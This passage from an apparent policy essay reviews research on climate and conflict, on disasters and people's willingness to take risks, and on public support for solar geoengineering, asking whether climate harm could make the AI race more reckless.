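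In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme argues that the 2019 study blurs "climate" with climate change. Kraan and Mach (2019), in *A new approach to assessing the climate-conflict relationship*, say the experts agreed that climate influences conflict through both its variability and its change. A natural drought in the 1930s could therefore count towards the 3–20%, so the share due to human-caused warming must be smaller, though no one in the study seems to say how much smaller.

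Much of the experts' disagreement was about statistical studies. In one influential study, described in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2024), Miguel and co-authors found that low rainfall slowed national economic growth and so made civil war more likely. Rainfall is useful for testing cause because a war can ruin an economy but can't cause a drought, so if wars follow dry years, the dry years probably contributed. Burke and co-authors found a similar association between heat and conflict in sub-Saharan Africa, as did Hsiang and co-authors in countries that El Niño affects. According to *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, a review by Hsiang and others of research from 1986 to 2013 concluded that climate had a large effect on modern conflict.

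Buhaug and others strongly contested these results, and several later studies found little or no effect of temperature on conflict. The rainfall argument also has a weakness, because rain affects fighting in ways unrelated to income. For example, a wet year can let rebels live off the land or give cattle raiders thick vegetation to hide in. A link between rainfall and war therefore doesn't show that poverty was the cause.

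Another objection, which Mach and colleagues raise in their 2020 article, is that studies concentrate on places such as Kenya and Syria because data are available there or because the cases are famous. Researchers who mostly study droughts that came before wars will see a connection even if most droughts pass without violence. Mach and colleagues want researchers to study places where, say, an export crop failed and nobody fought.

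Researchers have reached very different conclusions about drought's role in Syria's civil war. Kelley and co-authors made a strong case that drought helped start the war, but Selby, Daoudy and others then showed that such claims went too far. More recent work partly supports the idea, finding that unusually low rainfall was at least one cause, though presumably less important than the others it combined with.

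Newer studies use finer data and agree more with one another. Xie and colleagues find a growing consensus that drought raises the risk of violence, more for riots and fights between communities than for large civil wars. This happens only under some conditions, such as when people depend on farming, lack wells and irrigation, or face ethnic discrimination. The effect of temperature is often small. Surveys and similar evidence also suggest that during droughts people become less altruistic, more openly hostile to other groups and more willing to support political violence. This is the closest the literature comes to measuring enmity, but it covers people who are living through the drought themselves.

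Some counts of conflict look much more alarming. *Intersecting Futures* (2026), from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, states that conflicts over scarce water more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. The planet warmed far too little in two years to explain this on its own. The conflicts were concentrated in western and sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia and Latin America, which are not where companies build frontier AI, although the governments of India and Brazil care about the technology.

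### From civil wars to the states that lead in AI

Almost all of this evidence is about conflict within countries. Xie and colleagues left out wars between states because the literature suggests that climate is less likely to cause them, and the experts in the 2019 study also assessed only conflict within countries. The effect is clearest in poor, farm-dependent societies with weak states, and neither the United States nor China is such a society.

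The mechanism doesn't transfer well to AI either. Mach and colleagues think the most plausible explanations of the link between climate and conflict involve economic shocks. When a harvest fails, a young farmer has less to lose by joining a rebellion. Baum reasons the same way about the sick and penniless player of Russian roulette, and this reasoning makes sense for the farmer. But people don't join AI laboratories because a harvest failed, and the US and Chinese governments have many other reasons to compete.

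Climate harm could still reach the leading states indirectly, for example through food prices. In 2010, bad weather and export bans in major grain-producing countries pushed up prices around the world, which destabilised importing countries in the Middle East and North Africa. An export ban comes at other states' expense, so this is a modest example of climate stress and unfriendly policy occurring together. A second route is intervention by powerful states in wars elsewhere. Mach and colleagues list the political factors behind such interventions among the uncertainties that research is unlikely to remove.

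James Fearon, a political scientist who took part in the assessment, points out in Eco-Business' *Climate crisis raises risk of conflict* that changes in relations between states have heavily influenced levels of armed conflict in the past. He thinks unprecedented climate change will probably affect those relations significantly this century, but that it is extremely hard to foresee whether this will lead to much more fighting. *Climate Change, Conflict, and Resource Extraction* quotes a similar view from the US Department of Defense, which in 2010 described climate change as a possible "accelerant of instability and conflict". Officials in the country with most of the leading AI laboratories have therefore thought about climate as a security problem, but this doesn't mean that climate change has made them more hostile to China.

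Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough illustration of the size of the effect. Suppose two rival laboratories know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5, which gives a 42% risk of disaster. Suppose also that climate is responsible for 3% to 20% of that enmity. This is a generous assumption, because the figures describe civil conflict and include natural variations in climate. Without climate's share, the risk would be between 35% and 41%, so climate would account for one to seven percentage points. By comparison, adding three more laboratories to the race raises the risk by 25 points.

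Seven points would be a very large effect if the danger is a disaster on the scale the model's designers have in mind. But that figure depends on the top of a range researchers estimated for something else, and one point or less seems more likely to me.

### Four scenarios for 2045

A different way to study the connection is to write stories about the future in which climate, AI and politics change together. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, a company's summary of a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, describes four of them:

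| World politics in 2045 | Emissions | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and powerful companies dominate | High, with more than 4 °C of warming by 2100 | Unrestricted acceleration |
| States cooperate loosely through shared norms | Medium | Restraint |
| States cooperate through formal rules and institutions | Medium | Rapid acceleration |
| A world state | Low | Controlled, intensive use |

In the story about markets, a company called Neos has acquired military AI and taken over parts of the US armed forces. As heatwaves and drought spread, it sells places in enclosed, climate-stable habitats to people who can pay. Its projects make the weather more volatile elsewhere, and rival companies mobilise against it. In this story, climate damage, rivalry and reckless AI all get worse together.

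The table supports the claim about climate and AI less than the story does. The two worlds with medium emissions have roughly the same climate but differ in how states cooperate, and one holds AI back while the other speeds it up. The world with the worst climate does have the least restrained AI, but weak government could cause both if a state could regulate neither power stations nor laboratories. In the world state, people became wary of AI because of crises that AI and autonomous weapons had caused, not because of climate damage.

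Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is consistent, and they can reveal assumptions that readers had not noticed. They can't show how likely the chain is, because the writers decide what happens. Grand-Clément (2024) warns that the scenarios in *International Security in 2045*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, are meant to prompt discussion, not to predict. The Stockholm Environment Institute makes the same point about the long-term scenarios that climate scientists use, and its researchers argue that those scenarios should take more account of AI.

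Other writers have drawn opposite scenarios from similar facts. Global Governance Futures' *The Future of Conflict in an Age of Climate Extremes* includes one scenario in which climate disruption changes the nature of conflict between nations, and another in which cooperation on climate policy grows as new regional blocs form. Both are plausible, and the exercise gives no reason to expect one over the other.

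### Would slower growth ease the race?

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, believes that the danger from AI and the damage to the environment come from the same source, an economy that rewards growth above everything else. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he supposes that engineers can already give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that companies in a lightly regulated market then use it.

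He thinks the result would still be terrible. Competition favours the companies that reinvest the most, and a company can reinvest only what is left of its output after wages, payments to investors, wear and tear, and taxes. Companies that use superintelligence to cut those costs will outgrow the rest. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Owners do no better, because companies that pay dividends grow more slowly than those that don't. Companies end up growing for no one's benefit, and the environment suffers too.

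Pueyo proposes degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy that uses less energy and material, shares wealth more equally and depends less on competition. He suggests, for example, that auditors could score companies on their social and environmental record, including how dangerous their software is. He hopes the rich will support the change because, by his argument, they have as much to fear as anyone. He briefly adds that such an economy might slow technological change to a more manageable pace, because companies would be under less pressure to innovate.

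In the race model, this would be a fall in enmity. If a rival's success no longer meant bankruptcy or loss of power, a laboratory would mind it less and could be more careful. But this would work only if all the main competitors changed. A country that slowed down alone would leave the race to the others. In the model, this could make the leader safer if that country had been second with no one close behind, but it would make the new leader less safe if that country had been leading.

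Climate damage would also slow growth, but I doubt that this would calm the AI race. Degrowth relies on redistribution and agreement, whereas a drought takes income from people without their consent. Conflict researchers find economic shocks the most plausible mechanism linking climate to conflict, so the same fall in income could increase hostility while reducing the money available for new data centres. Pueyo thinks the degrowth reforms have to come before a point of no return, possibly long before anyone builds a superintelligence, which leaves little time for the politics to change.

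### Shared danger and cooperation

People who face the same threat sometimes work together. Xie and colleagues cite studies by Walch and Ide which found that fighting tends to die down for a while when a disaster hurts the parties to a conflict. But if the disaster weakens the state and leaves the rebels unharmed, the rebels tend to fight harder. This resembles the race model, where a shock's effect on the lead depends on who it hits. Mach and colleagues treat conflict and cooperation as compatible, and they point to institutions for sharing rivers across borders as one of the better-understood ways to keep the peace.

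Armstrong and colleagues want something similar for AI. They suggest building trust between countries, sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects, and agreeing to be more careful than competition would allow. Climate diplomacy could help if it gave officials from rival countries practice at this. In *Governing the unprecedented*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who works on climate governance describes three decades of climate talks as the most visible experiment in managing a civilisation-scale risk, and complains that people working on AI make little use of it.

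The experiment hasn't gone especially well. Mach and colleagues wrote in 2020 that efforts to reduce emissions remained ineffective at the global scale, and the latest projections still show well over 2 °C of warming. Countries can also cooperate on one issue while competing on another, so a successful climate agreement wouldn't necessarily reduce the enmity that matters for AI. Still, the talks have kept rivals negotiating for thirty years, and a severe climate shock could just as easily make them more willing to compromise as less willing. The research on armed conflict gives no strong reason to expect either reaction from the governments that lead in AI.

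## Experiments and field studies: do disasters make people, firms and leaders take more risk?

Baum's and Bostrom's models describe what a careful person should choose when life gets worse. Economists have tested what people actually choose by offering gambles to people recently hit by a flood, storm or earthquake.

Many of the disasters studied were earthquakes and tsunamis, which are not climate disasters. The studies are still useful because losing a house to an earthquake probably changes a person's attitude to risk in much the same way as losing it to a flood.

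### Two opposite predictions

The best-known reason to expect more risk-taking is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge outcomes mostly as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already had, rather than by their total wealth. As a result, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

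Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five chose the certain money, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was larger.

After a disaster, the reference point may take a while to catch up with reality. Kahneman and Tversky expected a person who "has not made peace with his losses" to accept gambles that he would otherwise refuse. Suppose that a shopkeeper has lost $100 in a flood and can have either $50 for certain or a coin flip for $100. In a formula that the two psychologists later fitted to people's choices, the value of a gain or loss grows with its size to the power 0.88. If the shopkeeper has accepted the loss, the certain $50 is worth 31.3 units and the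 coin flip 28.8, so he takes the money. If he still compares everything with his life before the flood, the $50 leaves him $50 short, which feels like −31.3. The coin flip gives him an even chance of being $100 short or back where he started, which averages −28.8, so he flips the coin. (The formula also makes losses loom larger than gains, but that doesn't change which option he prefers.)

A coin flip can attract someone who has suffered a loss because it could undo the whole loss. Advanced AI might attract someone for the same reason if they believe it could repair a damaged climate, but an AI that only processed insurance claims faster would not.

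Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton predicted nearly the opposite for organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that an organisation under threat takes in less information and concentrates authority at the top, and so relies on what it already knows how to do. This works well when the threat is familiar and badly when it is new. On this theory, a water authority that has always opened its gates by hand would keep doing so after a record flood and put off the AI system it had been considering.

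But the theory also implies that an agency that already automates whatever it can will fall back on more automation in a crisis. Concentrating authority at the top could also exclude from the decision the engineer or lawyer who would have insisted on a longer trial.

### Studies that found more risk-taking

The cleanest evidence for prospect theory comes from Brisbane, Australia, where a flood peaked in January 2011. Page, Savage and Torgler (2012), in *Variation in Risk Seeking Behavior in a Natural Experiment on Large Losses*, studied streets at the edge of the flood, where water entered some houses while neighbouring ones stayed dry. No one could have predicted exactly where the water would stop, and the two groups of homeowners did not differ noticeably in income, age, insurance or pre-flood house value.

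About two months later, research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study went door to door with a questionnaire. As a reward, people could choose $10 or a lottery scratch card that cost $10 in shops and had a top prize of $500,000. The flood had affected 94 of the 201 homeowners in the main analysis, and these 94 were about 50% more likely than their neighbours to choose the card. Homeowners just inside the flood line estimated the loss in their home's value at about $70,000 more than homeowners just outside it did, so the top prize would easily have covered the loss.

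Page and colleagues measured a choice over $10, and only about a fifth of the people they approached took part. People whose homes had been damaged might also have taken the risk for fun. But the comparison between neighbours is strong, and the result is what Kahneman and Tversky predicted.

A study of evacuees from Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, found a similar result at first. *Risk loving after the storm* (Eckel, El-Gamal and Wilson, 2009) offered gambles to evacuees shortly after they arrived in Houston, to a second group of evacuees a year later, and to Houston residents from similar backgrounds. The first group showed a strong preference for risk. Eckel and colleagues attribute this to stress and negative emotion soon after the hurricane. This mechanism differs from a fixed reference point, and its effect would fade sooner, since people may calm down long before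 they recover their money. Page and colleagues object that different kinds of people arrived in different waves, so the difference between the two groups of evacuees may have had nothing to do with recovery.

The largest of these three studies avoids that problem by following the same people. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) used a national survey of 3,221 people in Japan, conducted a month or two before the great earthquake of March 2011 and again about ten months after it. Both times, people said how much they would pay for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen, about $1,000. The researchers compared their answers with how hard the ground had shaken where they lived.

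The study found no systematic change in willingness to take risks across the whole sample, but men in the places that shook hardest became more willing to take them. For every tenfold increase in the force of the shaking above a threshold, men's measured aversion to risk fell by about 8%, or roughly half the gap between men and women before the earthquake. Men in those places also gambled more often, and there was weaker evidence that they drank more. Women became slightly more cautious, though that result was not robust. The published version follows the survey for five years, and the change in the men was still about as large at the end, according to the American Economic Association's description.

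Almost nobody in Hanaoka and colleagues' sample lived where the tsunami struck or near the damaged nuclear plant. The participants had been through a strong earthquake but mostly had not lost their homes, so this evidence fits the shopkeeper's story less well than the evidence from Brisbane.

### Studies that found more caution

A study in rural Indonesia found the opposite. For *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, Cameron and Shah (2013) visited about 1,550 people in 120 villages in East Java and had each of them choose one of six gambles for real money. In every gamble, the player guessed which hand held a blue marble. The safest gamble paid 10,000 rupiah, about a day's wage, whether the guess was right or wrong. The two riskiest paid 20,000 on average, but far more for a right guess than a wrong one.

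People in villages that had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were seven percentage points less likely to choose one of the two riskiest gambles, 41% below the rate of around 17% elsewhere. None of the disasters had killed anyone in these villages, so fairly ordinary damage seems to have been enough to reduce risk-taking.

Cameron and Shah explain the caution by background risk, the danger that people already face and can't avoid. After a flood, villagers greatly overestimated the chance of another one within a year, and people who think they already face a high risk have good reason to avoid taking on more. The Brisbane homeowners also became more likely to expect another flood, but this expectation did not predict who took the scratch card, possibly because the wet season was ending and they had decades of experience of dry years, while the Indonesian villagers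 lived where earthquakes and floods are common.

Cassar, Healy and Von Kessler (2017) ran experiments in rural areas of Thailand that the 2004 tsunami had hit. They found that survivors had become more averse to risk and more impatient, and that the change was long-lasting. Survivors were also more generous to others. If these attitudes carried over to political decisions about AI, generosity would favour cooperation, but impatience would make a long safety trial harder to accept.

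A much broader study, *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024), used measures of people's preferences from 64 countries. It also found that recent exposure to disasters made people more averse to risk on average, as well as less patient and, unlike the Thai survivors, less generous. The effects were strongest among people least able to recover, such as those in poor countries.

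Some studies also find this caution in how people handle their own money. Avdeenko and Eryilmaz find that a flood made people more averse to risk and that households led by men became 8.5 percentage points more likely to own life insurance. *Natural disasters and risk aversion* examines trades in US municipal bonds, which cities and counties sell to raise money, and finds that local investors temporarily became more cautious after a disaster.

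### Adding the studies up

The most complete attempt to combine this research is a master's thesis, *Stability of Risk Preferences in the Field* (Baumann, 2023). It covers 58 articles on natural disasters, the COVID-19 pandemic, economic crises and violence, which it counts as 66 separate results. People took less risk after the shock in 31 of these results and more in 18, while the other 17 showed no effect or mixed effects.

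The results differ for natural disasters alone. The counts below come from Baumann's list of studies, but the grouping into richer and poorer countries is not his.

| Results | More risk | Less risk | Mixed | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural disasters | 13 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Measured within a year | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Measured one to five years later | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| In rich countries | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
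| In poorer countries | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Pandemic, economic crises and violence | 5 | 20 | 2 | 7 |

(Two results came from more than five years after the disaster, and one study covers both Japan and the Philippines, so the rows in the middle don't add up to 32.)

Slightly more of the results on natural disasters point towards risk than towards caution. Baumann could calculate a standardised effect for 21 of them, and the average was −0.009 standard deviations, a very small shift towards caution. If people were ranked from most cautious to boldest, a disaster with that effect would move the person in the middle from the 50th percentile to about the 49.6th. The Brisbane flood, with an effect of 0.28, would move that person to the 61st.

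Baumann's analysis suggests that the average effect is near zero because disasters make some people bolder and others more cautious, rather than because they do almost nothing. He calculates that a future study of some shock could easily find an effect anywhere from −0.72 to 0.54, a range that covers large changes in both directions. Good studies can therefore be cited to argue either that disasters make people reckless or that they make people cautious.

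The difference between rich and poor countries would matter for AI if it were real, because rich countries and China build the most advanced systems. Baumann also lists a Chinese study of 1,072 people, who took more risk within three months of a disaster. But five results against two is weak evidence of a difference between rich and poor countries. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give five or more heads 23% of the time. When Baumann combined all types of shock, he found no significant difference between Western, rich, democratic countries and others.

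Economic crises gave the clearest result. Across eight results, mostly about the 2008 financial crisis, people became more cautious by 0.18 standard deviations on average. This counts against the claim about AI, because climate change is likely to harm rich countries largely through economic losses such as insurance costs, lost jobs and weaker public budgets. If a climate-driven recession had the same effect as the 2008 crisis, it would make people less willing to take risks on average. Baumann warns against putting much confidence in this result, because there are few studies and he ran many tests.

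The thesis has one author, who classified every study himself. He advises readers to trust the direction of each study's effect more than its exact size, because the studies used such different methods. He also doubts the most extreme estimate, an effect of −1.94 for the Thai tsunami. Leaving that study out roughly halves the average across all shocks, from −0.09 to −0.05.

### Why the results differ

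Time since the disaster explains some of the disagreement. In *Evolution of risk aversion over five years after a major natural disaster*, Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023) followed Indonesians for five years after the 2004 tsunami and asked them to choose between hypothetical streams of income. People hit directly by the tsunami were more willing to take risks than others, but only for about a year. The researchers suggest that survivors accepted more financial risk while they were rebuilding their lives. Cameron and Shah's villagers, by contrast, answered up to three years after their floods and earthquakes.

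Results differ even within Indonesia, and time doesn't fully explain why. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences in Indonesia* (2021) reports that people became more cautious and stayed so for a decade, particularly after earthquakes, which kill more people than the country's more frequent disasters. *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences After a Disaster* (Rockmore, 2021) found that the effects of the 2006 earthquake near Yogyakarta differed between men and women a year later and had vanished within eight years.

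Rockmore thinks that recovery efforts helped the effects fade. This fits prospect theory, because a homeowner who is paid for the full damage is back at the reference point and has no loss to win back. Relief payments could therefore reduce the temptation to gamble, and a country that can't afford them might see more risk-taking. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that payments couldn't explain the change among Japanese men, mostly because very few people in the sample would have received any.

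How much a person lost also seems to matter. Baumann describes a study of the tsunami in Sri Lanka in which people became more willing to take risks only if they had been injured or displaced or had their property damaged. A flood that ruins 5,000 homes and frightens a million people might then make those 5,000 households more willing to take risks, but not the rest of the million, who have far more votes.

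The results also differ by sex and by the type of question people are asked. On a Philippine island after a typhoon, it was women who became clearly bolder, the reverse of the pattern in Japan. One study that Baumann includes found that during the pandemic people described themselves as less willing to take risks but chose riskier lotteries when real money was at stake. An opinion poll and an experiment could therefore give opposite results for the same people at the same time.

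Some of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' designs. Most of the Japanese findings disappeared when Hanaoka and colleagues used only the answers from after the earthquake. Cautious people had tended to live in places with a lower predicted earthquake risk, so the regions already differed beforehand. Researchers who can collect data only after a disaster, as many must, can mistake such differences for effects of the disaster. But Baumann found no significant difference in average results between studies that measured people before and after a disaster and those that measured them only after. The time since the disaster and the use of real money made no significant difference either. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole pattern.

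### Executives and firms

Decisions about AI are mostly up to organisations and their leaders. *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2017), by Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau, compares fatal disasters in the places where American chief executives grew up with the later behaviour of the companies they led.

Executives who had lived through disasters without extreme consequences as children ran companies that took more risk, borrowing more, holding less cash and buying other firms more often. Those who had seen the worst disasters ran more cautious companies. One interpretation is that children who see a flood pass without much harm learn that dangers are survivable, while those who see neighbours die learn the opposite. Baumann puts the overall effect at 0.08 standard deviations, so even the bolder executives differed only slightly from others.

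*Scarred by Nature* (Gavresi and Sintos, 2025) found only greater caution. People who experienced natural disasters between the ages of 18 and 25 were significantly more averse to risk later in life. The study sampled ordinary people, who may differ from the unusual few who run large companies.

Any effect of childhood disasters on how executives take risks would take decades to appear. A ten-year-old who lives through a wildfire in 2026 is unlikely to run a major company before the 2050s. If the most important decisions about AI safety come in the next decade or two, the executives who make them grew up between the 1970s and 1990s. Childhood disasters could still influence them, but human-caused warming contributed much less to those disasters than to today's.

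Firms may also adopt new technology after a disaster without anyone's attitude to risk changing. The Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties, and Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu show in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014) that landowners there then mechanised faster than landowners elsewhere. They had lost their cheap labour and needed machines to replace it. Similarly, a company that can no longer find people to work outdoors in extreme heat might buy robots or AI-controlled equipment.

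Disasters also encourage invention. Qing Miao and David Popp found in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (2014) that floods, droughts and earthquakes led to more patents for technologies that protect against them. Countries can also modernise by replacing what a disaster destroyed with better equipment, but Jesús Crespo Cuaresma, Jaroslava Hlouskova and Michael Obersteiner found in *Natural Disasters as Creative Destruction?* (2008) that among developing countries only the relatively well-off ones gained from this.

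These studies measure speed and invention, but not how carefully anyone tested the new machines. A farmer who buys a proven tractor a few years early takes little extra risk.

### Leaders who gamble for resurrection

A government's reasons for taking risks can differ from a homeowner's. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), by George Downs and David Rocke, describes a leader who keeps fighting a losing war because defeat would mean losing office anyway. Economists also use "gambling for resurrection" to describe a nearly bankrupt bank making very risky loans, since its owners keep the profits if the loans pay off and have little left to lose if they don't.

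Here is an invented example. After two ruinous floods, a prime minister is certain to lose the next election unless incomes rise by at least 5%. A sensible rebuilding plan would raise them by 2%. A rushed national AI programme has a 20% chance of raising them by 6% and an 80% chance of cutting them by 3%, an average fall of 1.2%. The rebuilding plan is better for the country, but the prime minister cares mostly about staying in office and has no chance of re-election with that plan, compared with a 20% chance with the AI programme.

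The gamble can attract a prime minister whose attitude to risk hasn't changed, because its worst outcome is no worse for them than the safe option. If a benefits system fails, the prime minister loses only an election that was already lost, but a disaster that kills everyone would kill the prime minister too. Gambling for resurrection could therefore explain a hasty deployment in a ministry much better than a gamble with extinction, unless the leader didn't believe in the danger.

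The disaster also has to put the leader's job at risk, and even then the leader has easier ways to keep it than taking a gamble. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. After a flood, a leader can therefore send relief money, which is quick and popular. An AI programme that takes six years to produce results would come too late for an election the next spring, though announcing it might help.

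After disasters, governments have relaxed rules that would have slowed recovery. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government temporarily waived fuel standards and suspended the law on minimum wages for federal construction contracts in the affected areas. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's governor suspended environmental reviews for people rebuilding their homes. But rules about the hazard itself often get stricter. Florida, for example, adopted a tougher statewide building code in the years after Hurricane Andrew destroyed whole neighbourhoods in 1992.

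If this pattern holds for AI, climate disasters would tend to weaken the rules on it. After a flood, a safety trial for an AI tool that promises faster relief would look like a delay to the recovery, and nobody would blame AI for the flood and demand tighter control of it. But these few examples can't show how often this happens, and the waivers were mostly temporary and involved well-understood risks.

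Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) and found that, for disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had expected the opposite, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. If so, a climate emergency could weaken oversight of AI even if it did not change leaders' attitudes to risk.

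### From a scratch card to an AI system

The studies with the strongest designs are about the choices least like decisions on AI. A homeowner in Brisbane who chooses a scratch card risks $10 of her own money. A minister who approves an untested AI system risks other people's homes or lives, usually after advice from lawyers and officials, and may have to defend the decision in public. A laboratory that releases a frontier model early could endanger people everywhere, and its executives have probably not lost anything to a flood.

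Attitudes to risk carry over between situations to some extent. Cameron and Shah found that people who chose the safer gambles in their game were also less likely to take risks such as opening a business or changing jobs. As with advanced AI, nobody who chose the scratch card knew the odds. Page and colleagues note that people tend to dislike unknown odds when they stand to gain but may prefer them when they stand to lose. If so, uncertainty about AI might deter people in a damaged world less than economists would expect from ordinary gambles.

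But a minister or executive rarely decides alone. Even if one official in five becomes noticeably bolder after a flood, the others still have to agree to cancel a trial. A centralised emergency team of three would be easier to sway.

This research is also hard to apply to AI. In a lottery experiment, everyone can see which option is the risky one, but with AI it depends on what people are afraid of. For example, the staff of a regional flood agency might have become more cautious, as Cameron and Shah would predict, and be convinced that another flood will come next year. If a vendor offered them an AI system that controls the gates faster than people can, they might see a six-month trial as a gamble and buying the system as insurance, like the life insurance that households bought in Avdeenko and Eryilmaz's study. Their caution about floods would then lead them to take a risk with AI. So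 the studies in which disasters made people more cautious aren't evidence that climate change would make anyone more careful with AI, and the scratch cards in Brisbane are poor evidence that it would make people less careful.

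## Surveys: do people who feel climate harm accept riskier technology?

Pollsters have asked people directly which technologies they would accept, something lottery experiments can't show. They have mostly asked about solar geoengineering, which Seth Baum treats as a parallel to advanced AI.

### Solar geoengineering in 30 countries

The largest survey is *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024), by Chad Baum (not the Baum cited earlier), Fritz and colleagues. They questioned 30,284 people online in 30 countries between August and December 2022, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read short descriptions of three ways to reflect sunlight: adding particles to the stratosphere, brightening clouds over the sea, and reflecting it from space. The other two groups read about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, such as planting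 forests or building machines to capture it. Each description mentioned some drawbacks. People then rated their support for research, small trials and broad deployment from 1 ("strictly reject") to 5 ("fully support").

People in the Global South, which roughly means the poorer countries, gave higher ratings to all three forms of solar geoengineering. They also differed from people in the Global North in several ways that could explain this:

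| Average answer | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 37 |
| Worry about climate change (1–5) | 3.64 | 4.07 |
| Expected personal harm from it (1–4) | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| Experienced a major natural disaster in the past three years | 33% | 53% |
| Agreement that science and technology will solve climate change (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.81 |

The researchers counted Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which are rich, as part of the Global South. Brutschin, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Drivers and attitudes of public support for technological solutions to climate change*, regrouped the same countries by income and still found a large gap. More than 60% of people in middle-income countries supported deploying solar geoengineering, compared with about 40% in high-income countries.

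The gap was also wider for the more worrying technologies. Stratospheric particles scored 3.68 in middle-income countries and 3.05 in high-income ones, while planting forests scored 4.50 and 4.35. People in some countries may give higher ratings to anything a pollster shows them, but that habit alone should have produced a similar gap for forests. (Forests were already near the top of the scale, so there was less room for a gap.)

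These results fit the idea that climate harm makes people accept riskier technology, but people can also support a risky technology because they don't think it is very risky. People in the Global South were less worried than people in the North that solar geoengineering would have unintended side effects or threaten humans and nature. They were also more likely to think that it could be done safely and would be cheaper than cutting the use of fossil fuels. Seth Baum's dilemma arises only for people who see the danger, and many of these respondents seem to have seen less of it. Their worry about the climate may have made them hopeful about solar geoengineering, but one survey at one time can't show that.

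When Baum and colleagues asked which measures would be necessary before anyone used solar geoengineering, people in the Global South were more likely than people in the North to choose international oversight, an expert report on the technologies, and national restrictions. They also chose government funding more often, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to select more options. Still, nothing in these answers suggests that a public under climate pressure wants to drop normal checks, and dropping them is the kind of risk-taking that matters most for AI.

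Age is a serious rival explanation. Once Baum and colleagues accounted for the average age of each country's population, whether the country was in the North or the South no longer mattered. Younger countries also tend to be more worried about the climate, and 30 countries are too few to separate the effects of age and worry with confidence. *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions*, which uses the same surveys, reports that support for seven of the ten technologies falls with age, while support for the three nature-based ones rises.

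Other work on individuals' beliefs does support a link with climate worry. Fritz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Climate beliefs, climate technologies and transformation pathways*, found in 22 countries that people who worried more about climate change, or expected it to harm them personally, supported these technologies more. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* reports a related result from Singapore and the United States, where people who had come across more information about climate change were more supportive.

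### Results that fit less well

*Public opinion about solar radiation management* (Contzen, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 2,248 members of the public and 4,583 students in 20 countries. The researchers recorded how vulnerable each country is to climate change, because earlier research suggested that vulnerable people might be more open to solar geoengineering out of desperation.

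Acceptance was highest in the study's five Global South countries, which fits that suggestion. But it was lowest in the group of Kazakhstan, Mexico, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey. The ten Western countries fell in between, though nearly all of them have very low vulnerability, while vulnerability in the lowest-acceptance group ranges up to medium. Countries within each group also differed a great deal, and Contzen and colleagues advise looking at each country individually.

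Their respondents come closer to Seth Baum's dilemma than those in the 30-country survey. On average, people expected solar geoengineering to have mostly negative consequences and to be only slightly effective, but Contzen and colleagues think they might still tolerate it as a last resort. That reluctance was the average across all 20 countries and was not specific to the vulnerable ones.

Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* found that about eight in ten people in Japan and South Korea called climate change a major threat to their country in 2025. Yet an earlier survey of six Asia-Pacific countries by Sugiyama and others found less support in those two countries than in Australia for putting particles into the stratosphere. The polls are several years apart, but they show that widespread alarm about climate change doesn't guarantee support for the technology.

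Americans are also wary of solar geoengineering. *Not Yet Partisan* (Policy & Politics, 2026) summarises a 2022 survey of 3,210 US adults by Koski and Manson. Support was moderate for laboratory research, lower for field trials and for deployment in an emergency, and very limited for immediate use. Yet the claim predicts that people would be less cautious in an emergency. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found more opposition than support even for research.

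Very few people in any of these countries knew much about the subject. About 61% of public respondents in Contzen and colleagues' sample knew "nothing at all" about it beforehand, so they were mostly reacting to a text they had read minutes earlier. Baum and colleagues warn that such answers could be "pseudo-opinions" that change easily with new information.

### What people think of AI

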